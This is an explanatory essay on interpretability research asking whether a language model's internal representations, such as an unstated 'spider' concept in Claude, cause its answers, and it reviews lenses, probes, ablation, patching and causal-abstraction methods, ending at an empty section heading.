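# Do a Language Model's Internal Activations Do the Thinking, or Only Mirror Text? The Causal Evidence and Its Limits

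## The claim, and five ways in which activations might only mirror text

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Anthropic's Claude, write text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next. They often correctly answer questions that take more than one step to work out, without writing down any of the steps. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". A person would work this out by first thinking of a spider. The word "spider" is in neither the prompt nor the answer, but Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that it appears inside the model, in the numbers that the middle stages of its computation produce.

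That inner "spider" may have been a step toward the answer "8", or it may only have reflected something else, such as the words of the prompt, words the model was about to write, or the many human texts about spiders in its training data. The difference matters because Anthropic hopes to use such readings to notice when a model is pursuing something it does not write down. A reading of something that plays no part in the model's behavior would be a poor guide to what the model will do next.

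### From prompt to answer

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The language model then processes the tokens in a series of stages called layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, usually several thousand long, for each token position. Each of these lists is called an activation.

In each layer, a component called attention moves information between positions, so that what the model computed at "webs" can reach the final "is". Another component processes the information within each position. Both add their results to the list already there. This running list is called the residual stream, and it works as a memory shared by all the layers. At the bottom of the model, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the top, a fixed multiplication turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become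 probabilities for the next token. Each run through the layers produces one token, which the program adds to the text before running the model again.

So whatever connects "the animal that spins webs" with "8" has to happen within a single run, before the model has written anything.

In many experiments, a concept behaves like a direction, a pattern across the whole list of numbers rather than a single number, and an activation can have more or less of it. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and the direction for "spider" were (1, 0). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 3, the strength of "spider" in that activation. The calculation works the same way with several thousand numbers. Models seem to represent more concepts than an activation has numbers, so the directions overlap, which makes it hard to change one concept without changing others.

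Any "spider" direction inside a model emerged during training, without anyone programming it. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across a huge body of text, most of it human writing, and its internal settings are adjusted whenever a prediction is off. This produces a base model. Post-training then teaches it to behave as an assistant, in this case one named Claude.

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, gives a decent argument for expecting a model to represent a concept as a consistent direction in its activations. It appears in Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. Models can solve problems like (3 + 4) × 2 in a single run. The natural method needs a 7 at some point, though 7 is in neither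 the problem nor the answer. Later layers can get that 7 only through the residual stream, so it has to be somewhere in the activations, and earlier research suggests that it will be represented as a direction. If many later processes might need the same concept, using one consistent direction for it is also more efficient than using a separate format for each process. Nanda compares this to well-organised code, in which the parts communicate through clear interfaces.

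The argument is strong for problems that require an intermediate step, but weaker for the spider sentence alone. Web-spinning and eight legs appear together so often in writing that a model might link them directly, without first representing "spider".

### What Gurnee and colleagues claim

Gurnee and colleagues claim that Claude models maintain a small, privileged set of internal representations, and that the model can put these into words and uses them in its silent reasoning. They find the set with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which interprets an activation by its average effect on the words the model outputs now or later. Their "J-space" consists of the activations that can be built from a few J-lens directions. The J-space part of an activation accounts for at most about a tenth of the activation's variation, and meaningful words appear in it only from roughly a third of the way up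 the layers.

They take the J-space to be an approximation to a workspace, meaning a limited set of representations that many processes in the model can read and use. They ask five things of a workspace:

1. Report. The model can put the contents into words on request. When Claude has to think of a sport and then name it, the sport it names is typically the one that ranks high in the J-lens reading just before the answer.
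2. Control on instruction. The model can bring a concept into the workspace when someone tells it to. Claude received an instruction to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied out a sentence about a painting, and "orange" appeared in the J-space although the copied sentence had no fruit in it.
3. Silent reasoning. Intermediate results that the model never writes, such as "spider", sit in the workspace, and later steps take them from there.
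4. Use by many operations. A single representation of France can serve a question about the capital, another about the language and another about the continent.
5. Selectivity. Much routine processing, including the fluent continuation of ordinary text, gets by without the workspace.

Some of these five properties are more surprising than others. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says, so some link with report is almost guaranteed, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. The causal claim depends on silent reasoning, which is more surprising because a method that looks for sayable words might not have found the representations that a calculation uses.

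Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, objects in The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* that the other properties naturally accompany reportability, and asks how reportability could fail to involve internal reasoning or generalization. But a model can use information that is not in a reportable form at that moment. To break its lines at the right column, a model has to track how many characters it has written, yet Gurnee and colleagues found no trace of that count in the J-space while Claude was simply continuing a text. If information can be used without being reportable, we need experiments to find out when it is both.

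The idea of a workspace, and most of the list, comes from neuroscience. In global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, the brain is a collection of specialised processors that work in parallel and without awareness. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all the processors can read. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, summarise it in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). Gurnee and colleagues borrow the functions but leave out much of the anatomy, since a language model has no obviously separate processors and no loops within a run. Commentators disagree about how much of the theory still applies to language models.

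Because the theory is about consciousness, much of the public argument has been about whether Claude is conscious, which is a different claim from the one about spiders. In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block distinguished access consciousness, in which information is available for reasoning, action and report, from phenomenal consciousness, in which there is something it is like to have an experience. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on phenomenal consciousness. Axios' *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) noted on the day of the announcement that Anthropic had not shown that Claude feels anything.

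Causal responsibility is a weaker claim than either. The subtotal in a pocket calculator is causally responsible for the final sum, and hardly anyone concludes that the calculator feels something. Inferring that a system has experiences because one of its representations causes an output takes a further premise. Dehaene and Naccache supply one, since they hold that being conscious of something is simply its entry into the workspace. In the *External commentary*, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness in language models. Hoel thinks the case for AI consciousness rests on an unfalsifiable theory, but allows that reportable information may be useful for reasoning in several steps. People who disagree about whether a model has experiences can still agree about what caused it to answer "8".

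### Five mirror readings

The inner "spider" also appears in a model other than Claude. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, applied the J-lens to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and ranked first from layer 22 to layer 24, and at layer 25 the readings shifted to "legs" and "claws". An older and simpler method of reading the layers showed "eight" at layer 29. This order, from the animal to its parts to the number, is what one would expect if the model were reasoning in steps. It also fits at least five explanations in which the activations reflect text and the inner word does not do the reasoning.

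The simplest possibility is that "spider" might only echo the prompt. Writing about webs often mentions spiders, so a model that predicts text well will represent "spider" as soon as it reads "spins webs", whatever the question turns out to be. Such echoes do occur. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a list of words to read, "shark" alone brought "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean" into the J-space. They also found that mentioning a concept can prime it there almost as strongly as an instruction to focus on it. "Spider" may therefore appear because the prompt mentions webs, as "ocean" appeared after "shark", without any reasoning.

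Association explains the result of another of their prompts less well. The prompt described a series of choices between A and B, told Claude that the latest outcome had made it happy or sad, and asked it to consider whether to repeat the choice or switch. It named both strategies, but only the one that fitted the outcome was strong in the J-space. If the J-space only echoed the prompt, it should have contained both. This result doesn't rule out association for the spider sentence, because there the associated word is also the needed word.

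A second suspicion is that the J-lens only previews the output. Hoel suggests a version of this, on which the J-space is a fairly constant transformation of internal processing into output that starts at some layer and accumulates from there. The method gives this some support, because the lens measures a disposition to say things, and in the last few layers its readings do become the next token. The suspicion can also fit the spider case, even though the next token there is "8", because the lens counts effects on later words too, and a model that kept writing after "8" might well mention spiders. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes a commentator who calls everything the lens brings up "narrative-in-waiting". On this account, the model holds "spider" ready for a later sentence that it never writes, and the word plays no part in producing "8".

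A representation can be both a preview of later text and a cause of what the model writes. A poet who has settled on a rhyme chooses the earlier words of the line to lead up to it, and Gurnee and colleagues report that Claude's planned rhymes also shape its earlier words. The preview reading conflicts with the causal claim only if the representation does nothing except hold a word until the model outputs it.

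"Spider" could also be a by-product that nothing uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the plain-language version of the paper, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. The computation would run from "spins webs" to "8" through some other part of the activations. The "spider" direction would become active alongside it, but no later layer would read it. Examining the activations more closely cannot rule this out, because a model can encode information clearly without using it.

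Claude has idle words of this kind. When it reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears in its J-space whether it has to name the language or only continue the text. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" there, Claude still continued the text in fluent Spanish, so the word was idle in that task. It was not idle when Claude had to name the language, because the same replacement made Claude answer "French". So we should ask whether a particular representation does the reasoning or only mirrors it in a particular task, rather than asking this about the J-space as a whole.

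A fourth possibility is that activations matter only through written words. Many models write out a chain of thought before they answer, and every token they write becomes part of the input for the next run. A model that has written "the animal is a spider" can read the word back from the text and no longer needs to hold it internally. A single run has a fixed number of layers, and Gurnee and colleagues note that writing down intermediate results is the model's only way to deliberate for longer than that. All reasoning could therefore happen in the written text, with activations contributing by choosing each next word. But in the spider example Claude wrote nothing before "8", so someone who holds this view has to say that the answer needed only recall, not reasoning. Short questions answered without written steps therefore test the causal claim more cleanly than long problems, which mix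 inner and written steps.

The last of the five is imitation. People have often written that spiders spin webs and have eight legs, and Claude learned from their writing. Perhaps "spider" appears at this point because a human author would have had a spider in mind, and the model reproduces the form of human reasoning without reasoning itself. This is close to the old charge that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat learned associations. Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long think the J-space results count strongly against that charge, and Dehaene and Naccache agree.

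### Where a process was learned and what it does now

Imitation is about where the model got its inner "spider", whereas the other four (echo, preview, by-product and written words) are about what that "spider" does, or fails to do, while the model is running. These two questions have separate answers, but people on both sides of the argument often confuse them.

Copying may explain why a model has a structure, but the structure can still be useful. A child who learns from a teacher to carry the one in addition may have no idea why the procedure works, yet if someone erases the carried digit, the sum comes out wrong. Mowshowitz takes a similar view of the workspace, arguing that it makes sense for language models to develop one both because their core task is to predict or emulate beings that have workspaces and because a workspace is highly useful.

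The two questions also require different evidence. To learn about origin, researchers have to study training. Gurnee and colleagues found the J-space already present in a base model, so predicting text was enough to create it, and post-training then changed what goes into it. In an example from Anthropic, a user mentions taking a dangerous dose of a medicine and seems unaware of the danger. In the post-trained model, "WARNING" and "dangerous" appear in the J-space while the model is still reading the message, whereas in the base model they appear only once it begins to write a reply. These findings help explain how the J-space developed, but they don't show whether "spider" produced "8". To test that, researchers have to change the "spider" inside the finished model and look at the answer.

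The fact that a model learned only from human text therefore doesn't show that it isn't reasoning, and evidence that its activations help produce its answers doesn't rule out imitation. For the imitation reading to compete with the causal claim, the training text would have to supply the answer ready-made, so that the model recalls "8" from something close to a memorised sentence without using an intermediate representation of "spider". If so, replacing the inner "spider" with another animal should leave the answer at "8". When Gurnee and colleagues replaced it with "ant", Claude answered "6", which counts against ready-made recall in this case, provided that the edit changed only what they meant it to change.

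## How an intervention can show that a representation is used

The strength of the evidence from the swap of "spider" for "ant" depends on what it means for one part of a model to cause a change in another, and on how an edit can give misleading results.

### Setting a value and observing it

Most researchers who edit activations rely on an interventionist account of causation. The philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed its best-known versions. Roughly, X causes Y if setting X to a different value changes Y when everything else is held fixed, except the things through which X affects Y.

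Setting a value is different from observing it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, falling air pressure lowers the reading of a barometer and also brings a storm. A low reading is therefore a good sign of a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down by hand won't bring one on. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to x. For the barometer:

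P(storm | reading = low) > P(storm)

P(storm | do(reading = low)) = P(storm)

If the "spider" representation only mirrors text, it reliably accompanies the answer "8" because the prompt produces both, and changing the representation directly would not change the answer.

The edit has to meet Woodward's conditions for an intervention. To test whether X causes Y, an intervention must set the value of X by itself. Neither the intervention nor anything that causes it may affect Y except through X. The intervention must also leave Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial violates the second condition if patients recover because they expect the pill to work. Replacing "spider" with "ant" would violate it too if the "ant" direction contained some "6". The edit would then insert the answer directly, and we would not learn whether Claude had looked up the number of legs an ant has.

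Researchers can run the same sentence through a language model under any intervention they like and compare the outputs, as *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) points out. In this respect models are easier to study than patients, since nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. However, researchers can also set an activation to a value that no text would ever produce, and the model's reaction may then tell us little about how it normally works.

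### Why a successful probe does not show use

Before these edits became common, researchers mostly used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read some piece of information from activations, such as whether a word is a noun. If a probe succeeds on new sentences, the activations must contain that information in some form. But the probe may be computing much of the answer itself, and the model may never use what the probe finds.

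Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes on activations from ELMo, a 2018 language model, to sort words into 45 parts of speech. They then gave each word in the vocabulary one of the 45 labels at random, so that "dog" might always be number 17. Grammar can't explain these labels, so a probe can only memorise them. A probe with one hidden layer got 97.3% of the real labels and 92.8% of the random ones right. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the numbers in an activation, got 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones right.

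Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 4.5 points for the more powerful probe and 26.0 for the linear one, so the linear probe's slightly lower score is better evidence about ELMo. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still presents selectivity as a check on probes. But the random labels are an imperfect comparison. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that each word always keeps the same random label, whereas its real part of speech can depend on the sentence. A lookup table could therefore do well on the random task.

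Even a perfectly selective probe can't show whether the model uses the information the probe detects. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by removing the information from the activations of BERT, a model that predicts words from the text on both sides. They trained a linear probe on the activations and deleted the directions it relied on. They repeated this with a new probe on what was left, until no linear probe could do noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT could still predict the words of a sentence. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

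| Information | Accuracy of the probe | BERT's word accuracy, unedited | After removing the information | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a phrase starts here | 85.1% | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 94.1% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation to other words | 76.0% | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

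The probe identified the starts of phrases with accuracy well above the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT performed no worse when this information was removed. Removing parts of speech hurt its performance much more. Removing grammatical relations did even more damage, but it took out 738 directions, nearly the whole activation, and the last two columns show that removing 738 random directions did almost as much. Across the six properties that Elazar and colleagues tested, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much BERT's performance depended on the information, although six is a small number for judging a correlation.

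These results also show how easy it is to read too much into an edit that has no effect. Elazar and colleagues edited the activations just before BERT's final prediction, and they suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) used the same method on a task where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and removed the correct judgement from the activations. Performance hardly changed. The model must have used that judgement, because it had to output it, so the more plausible explanation is that the edit removed too little and other copies survived.

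### A network small enough to check

A toy network illustrates both kinds of mistake. It has one input, x, which it copies to two hidden units, u and v. The output is 2u.

If the input is 3, u and v are both 3 and the output is 6. A probe on v can recover x perfectly, and it could also predict the output, because the output is twice v for every input. But if we set v to 5 and leave u alone, the output is still 6. If we set u to 5 and leave v alone, the output becomes 10. More probing would never have revealed this difference, because u and v are equal for every input.

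A probe trained on both units might learn their average, which also gives x exactly. If we then edit the network along that direction by adding 2 to each unit, the output changes to 10. At least part of the direction therefore affects the output, but v did not cause the change. Directions in real models can mix used and unused parts in the same way, so a successful edit may mislead us about which part caused the change.

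Suppose u and v still copy x, but x can only be 0 or 1 and the output is "u or v", which is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. When x is 1, deleting either unit alone by setting it to 0 doesn't change the output, because the other unit is still 1. Someone who tried only these two separate deletions might conclude that neither unit matters, although deleting both changes the output to 0.

Geneticists face the same problem when a backup gene takes over from one they have disabled. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their solution, which is to keep the backup inactive and then vary the original gene. In the toy network, holding v at 0 makes the output depend entirely on u.

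A positive result is convincing only if the edit changed nothing besides the target representation. If the edit has no effect, the model may still be using a copy of the representation that the edit missed. A null result is also easier to interpret when the same edit is known to change something else. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" in Claude's activations didn't affect its fluent Spanish, but it did change which language Claude named, so the edit wasn't simply too weak.

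If the output is instead "u and v", which is 1 only when both units are 1, deleting either unit when the input is 1 changes the output to 0. When the input is 0, setting one unit to 1 leaves the output at 0. Each unit is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an output of 1, whereas in the "u or v" network each is sufficient but not necessary. Both networks use both units, so a representation can be in use even if it fails a test of necessity or sufficiency.

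### Ablation, patching, swaps and clamps

Ablation tests whether part of an activation is necessary by removing it. The simplest way is to set a neuron, or the activation's component along a direction, to zero. Researchers also replace the value with its average over many prompts, or with its value on another prompt. These replacements can have quite different effects, as *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) shows by putting them all on one scale. The scale is based on a neuron's values on a true statement and a false one with otherwise identical wording. The value on the statement the model is processing counts as +1, the value on the other statement as −1, and the midpoint, which no longer separates true from false, as 0.

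Suppose the neuron's value is 2 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. To remove the distinction, we would have to set the neuron to the midpoint, 4. Setting it to zero would put it 4 below the midpoint, twice as far as the true statement does, which doubles the signal the ablation was meant to delete. Later components also often partly compensate for an ablation, so the drop in performance can understate how much the ablated component normally contributes.

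Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from a run on another prompt. In Pearl's notation it is do(a = a(x′)), where a(x′) is the activation's value on the other prompt x′. This guarantees that some real text produces the inserted value, though its combination with the rest of the activation may still be unusual. Patching tests whether the inserted value is sufficient to produce the corresponding answer while the rest of the model works normally.

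The swap that turned "8" into "6" is a more selective edit. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues define it as

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), with c = V⁺h

Here h is the activation, V contains the two concept directions, c gives their strengths, and σ swaps those strengths. V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which is used to find the correct strengths even when the directions overlap.

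For example, an activation might have only three numbers, (5.6, 0.8, 7), where "spider" is (1, 0, 0) and "ant" is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The activation is then 5 parts "spider", 1 part "ant" and a remainder of (0, 0, 7). Exchanging the strengths gives 1 part "spider" and 5 parts "ant", which makes (4, 4, 7) with the remainder unchanged. If we had measured "ant" on its own, by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the activation and adding the results, we would have found a strength of 4 instead of 1, because 3 of the 4 comes from the overlap with "spider".

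A swap removes one concept and inserts another, so it combines the two kinds of test. If the model holds a second copy of "spider" that the edit doesn't change, that copy can compete with the inserted "ant". Some swaps may therefore fail even if the model always uses its internal representation of the animal.

A clamp holds part of an activation at its unedited value while something else changes. If we change the input of the first toy network from 3 to 5 but clamp u at 3, the output stays at 6, so the input's whole effect must pass through u. Gurnee and colleagues use clamps to test whether an effect passes through the J-space. When they edit the part of an activation outside the J-space and the answer changes, later layers may have written the concept back into the J-space and used it from there. Clamping the concept's J-space part blocks that route, so if the effect disappears, it must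 have depended on that route.

### How much of an effect passes through a representation

Mediation analysis uses these edits to measure direct and indirect effects. The method comes from statistics. In a typical problem, a drug gives patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches also affects their recovery. The drug has a direct effect on recovery and an indirect one through the aspirin, which is the mediator. Vig and colleagues applied the method to language models, with neurons and attention heads (separate units of the attention component) as the mediators.

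Their example is the prompt "The nurse said that". They measure gender bias as the probability that the next word is "he" divided by the probability that it is "she". For this prompt, the ratio is 3.1% divided by 22.4%, or about 0.14. For "The man said that", it is 31.5% divided by 2.4%, or about 13.1.

Write y(a, b) for this ratio when the prompt contains word a and the mediator has the value it would take with word b. The three effects are then:

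Total effect = y(man, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Direct effect = y(man, nurse) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

Indirect effect = y(nurse, man) / y(nurse, nurse) − 1

The total effect here is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. A researcher measures the direct effect by changing the word while holding the mediator at its original value, and the indirect effect by keeping the word but setting the mediator to the value it takes when the word is changed. Averaging over many sentences gives the effects for the model as a whole. In the spider case, the description of the animal corresponds to "nurse", the internal representation of "spider" is the mediator, and the number of legs is the outcome.

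Direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Suppose u is the mediator in the "u or v" network, and we measure effects as simple differences. Changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, so the total effect is 1. The direct effect, measured by making the same change while clamping u at 0, is also 1, because v carries the change. The indirect effect, measured by leaving the input at 0 and setting u to 1, is 1 as well. The direct and indirect effects therefore add up to 2. If the input goes from 1 to 0 instead, the total effect is −1, but the direct and indirect effects are both 0. So when someone reports that a certain share of an effect passes through a representation, we need to know which edit they used and which input they started from.

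In real models too, the effects of separate changes don't always add up to the combined effect. In the smallest standard version of GPT-2, Vig and colleagues found an effect of 112.3 when they changed all the neurons together, but the effects of changing neurons separately added up to only 4.0. Part of this gap probably comes from measuring effects as ratios, which multiply rather than add, but it still shows that changing neurons one at a time can greatly underestimate their combined effect. For attention heads, the direct and indirect effects did roughly add up to the total.

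The result also depends on the choice of mediator. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) argues for basing interpretability research on mediation analysis, and notes that many studies never explicitly define their basic causal units. Evidence about a single neuron is weak evidence about a direction across thousands of neurons, and vice versa, because changing the neuron may do almost nothing while changing the direction alters the answer.

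### Testing a whole procedure

A successful swap supports the claim that the model's internal representation of the animal affects its answer. The full causal claim is that the model works out the animal and then uses it to find the number of legs. Causal abstraction is a way to test that whole procedure. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* credits Atticus Geiger and colleagues with laying the foundations for applying it to neural networks in 2021, drawing on a mathematical theory by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern.

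The researcher writes the procedure as a small program with named variables, here "animal" and "legs", then proposes a map linking each variable to part of the model's activations. Formally, every state of the program must correspond to some state of the network, and interventions on the program must have the same effects as the corresponding interventions on the network.

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they test a sample. They might ask the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, then ask the same about the animal that makes honey. They then copy the part of the model's activations that they have matched to the program's "animal" variable from the honey run into the web run. The program returns 6 after the same change, because a bee has six legs. If the model also answers "6", the trial counts as a success. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of successes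 over many such pairs.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests an explanation by making changes that should not affect the model's answer if the explanation is correct. For example, if only the animal matters at some point in the computation, replacing the activation there with one from a different prompt about a spider should leave the answer at "8". If the answer changes, the explanation has left something out. A swap can succeed despite such an omission, so the two tests complement each other.

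### When the map does the work

Causal abstraction needs a map between the program and the network, which researchers at first had to guess. Geiger and colleagues later automated the search by training a linear map to make the interventions succeed. This training raises the same concern as probes do, that a powerful enough map might do the computation itself instead of finding it in the network.

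Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that this worry is serious. If the map can be arbitrarily complicated, then any program can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

1. The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts do.
2. Every layer keeps enough information to tell any two inputs apart.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
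4. The network has room for the program's variables in the right order.
5. The network gives correct answers on the task.

The proof relies on a layer keeping all the information about the input. A complicated map can therefore identify the input and calculate "animal" from it, even if the network never does. For the edited case, the map can then select an activation that happens to lead to the required answer, so the network needs no "animal" variable of its own.

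Experiments by Sutter and colleagues suggest that this happens in practice. One task was to continue sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They trained non-linear maps to match a simple program for this task to Pythia models, a family of small open language models. The match was perfect even for models with random settings, which had learned nothing. It also worked for the two smallest trained models, which couldn't do the task. So a high interchange-intervention accuracy alone doesn't show that a model implements the program.

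The most common restriction that reduces this problem is to allow only linear maps, which are too simple to do much computing. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear maps came close to a perfect match only by the end of training, and their success roughly followed the model's own, as we would hope if they were finding something in the model. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify this intuition, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so the maps may have learned part of the task themselves.

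Researchers can also test a map on material unlike its training examples. The non-linear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but did badly on sentences with new names. A map that had found the model's own way of solving the task should have worked on both. Another useful check is to repeat the search on an untrained network, since a match there can't reflect anything the network has learned.

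Restricting the maps to linear ones means they could miss something a model stores in a non-linear form. Researchers have found such forms in small networks. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model. That is somewhat reassuring, though researchers who mostly search with linear tools would be slow to find one.

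The spider swap is less vulnerable to this problem than a trained map because it is linear, and because Gurnee and colleagues computed its directions from a thousand general prompts without adjusting them to make swaps succeed. But the J-lens chooses directions by their effects on output, so the direction for "ant" might also include some of the direction for "6". Checking this requires a separate test.

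### What each explanation predicts

The table below applies these tests to the spider sentence. The swap replaces the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant". In the clamp, the researcher changes the prompt to refer to the animal that makes honey but holds the internal representation at "spider". If the model uses that representation to get its answer, it should still tend to say "8". Otherwise, the answer should change to "6" to match the new prompt.

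The echo and by-product readings predict the same result for every edit. Edits can distinguish both from the causal claim, but only the conditions under which "spider" appears can distinguish them from each other. The table includes imitation only as ready-made recall. One failed edit wouldn't refute the causal claim, as the "u or v" network shows, so the last column assumes edits that are strong enough to work elsewhere and reach every copy of the concept.

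| Explanation | When read | When swapped | When removed | When clamped | What would refute the causal claim instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | "Spider" appears before the answer forms | "6" | "8" becomes less likely, unless a copy survives | Mostly "8" | Any of the results below, if it held generally |
| Echo of the prompt | "Spider" appears whenever the prompt mentions webs, even if the question doesn't need the animal | "8" | "8" | "6" | Swaps fail even on questions that need the animal |
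| Preview of the output | "Spider" appears when the model is likely to mention spiders later | "8", but later sentences may mention ants | "8", but later sentences mention spiders less | "6", but later sentences may mention spiders | Swaps change only the words that name the animal, or change the answer only because "ant" contains "6" |
| Unused by-product | "Spider" reliably accompanies the right answer | "8" | "8" | "6" | Edits change what the model reports about the animal but never the answers that depend on it |
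| Effect only through written words | "Spider" may appear with or without written steps | "8" without written steps; "6" if the model first writes "ant" | "8" without written steps | "6" without written steps | Swaps stop working whenever researchers hold the written words fixed |
| Imitation, as ready-made recall | "Spider" may appear because human texts mention it in this context | "8" | "8" | "6" | Swaps fail on familiar facts and also on new combinations that no text states |

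## What can be read from the activations, and what reading cannot show

Before researchers could swap "spider" for "ant", they had to know which direction in the activations represented each animal. Reading activations along such directions takes much less work than editing them, and it is enough to test some of the mirror readings. The echo and preview readings both predict when a concept will appear, so a concept that appears at any other time is evidence against them.

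### From an activation to a list of words

If we change an activation at one layer and position and run the rest of the model, the last-layer activations change at that position and every later one. When the change is small, doubling it roughly doubles the effect, so a grid of slopes called the Jacobian can describe the relationship. Each entry is the change in one number of the last-layer activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation. In symbols, the Jacobian is ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), where h(t) is the earlier activation at position t and z(t′) is the last-layer activation at the same or a later position t′.

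A Jacobian from one prompt mixes what a direction generally makes the model say with how the model uses it in that prompt. For example, a small push along some direction might raise the score of the word "spider" by 1, 2, 1 and 2 in four prompts. The first prompt asks about legs, so the push also raises the score of "8" by 4 there, but it doesn't change that score in the other three. We would label the direction "8" if we used only the first prompt, but "spider" if we averaged over all four, because the average increase is 1.5 for "spider" and 1 for "8".

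Gurnee and colleagues average over a thousand passages of 128 tokens each, and over all pairs of positions within them. For each layer, this gives a single grid J:

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t), over passages and positions t ≤ t′

lens(h) = softmax(W norm(Jh))

Here W is the model's final matrix, which scores every token, and norm is the rescaling just before it. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In effect, the lens replaces all the remaining layers with one multiplication that is the same for every prompt. Sorting the tokens by score gives the word list researchers read. Each row of WJ is a J-lens vector, the direction for one token at that layer.

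The vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so the J-lens vectors overlap and researchers can build any activation from them in many ways. Suppose an activation had two numbers and the J-lens vectors were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (3, 4) is 3 times the first plus 4 times the second, or 5 times the third. To get a meaningful answer, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors, usually at most 25, and only positive multiples of them. The activations that can be built this way make up the J-space.

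If the limit in the toy example were one vector, the J-space would consist of three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 4) lies on one of them. The activation (4, 3) doesn't, so its J-space part is the nearest point on any ray, (2.88, 3.84), and the remainder is (1.12, −0.84). In a real model, software only approximates the nearest point. The J-space is therefore a product of the method. Neel Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, distinguishes it from the "cognitive space" inside the model that it is meant to approximate.

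### Two older lenses

The logit lens, the older method that found "eight" in Gemma, applies W directly to an earlier activation, as if every layer used the same format as the last one. It works well near the output but badly in earlier layers. In the Hugging Face article's Gemma example, the logit lens found "spider" only after layer 26, at least five layers later than the J-lens did.

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct for the change of format by training a translation for each layer. The training rewards the translation for matching the model's final prediction, so anything in the activation that correlates with the answer helps. Gurnee and colleagues compared all three lenses on a question about the colour of a planet, where the unstated concept is Mars:

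| Lens | How it reads an activation h | Top words, from lower to higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | W norm(h) | Meaningless fragments, then "Mars", then "red" |
| Tuned lens | W norm(Ah + b), with A and b trained to match the final prediction | "red" from 38% of the way up |
| J-lens | W norm(Jh) | "color", then "Mars", then "red" |

The tuned lens mostly does not show the intermediate step because it predicts the answer well. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, its advantage over the logit lens comes entirely from its learned bias term, b, which is the same for every activation.

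Gurnee and colleagues then assembled six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept and chose in advance where to look for it. The J-lens recovered more of these concepts than either of the other two methods on all six sets, although it beat the logit lens only modestly on two-hop questions. However, *J-Lens: a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens did better at almost every layer in the much smaller GPT-2 models.

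The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting Claude's next token in most layers. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest preview interpretation, in which the lens picks up the next word early. The lens may still preview words the model might write much later.

### What the average measures

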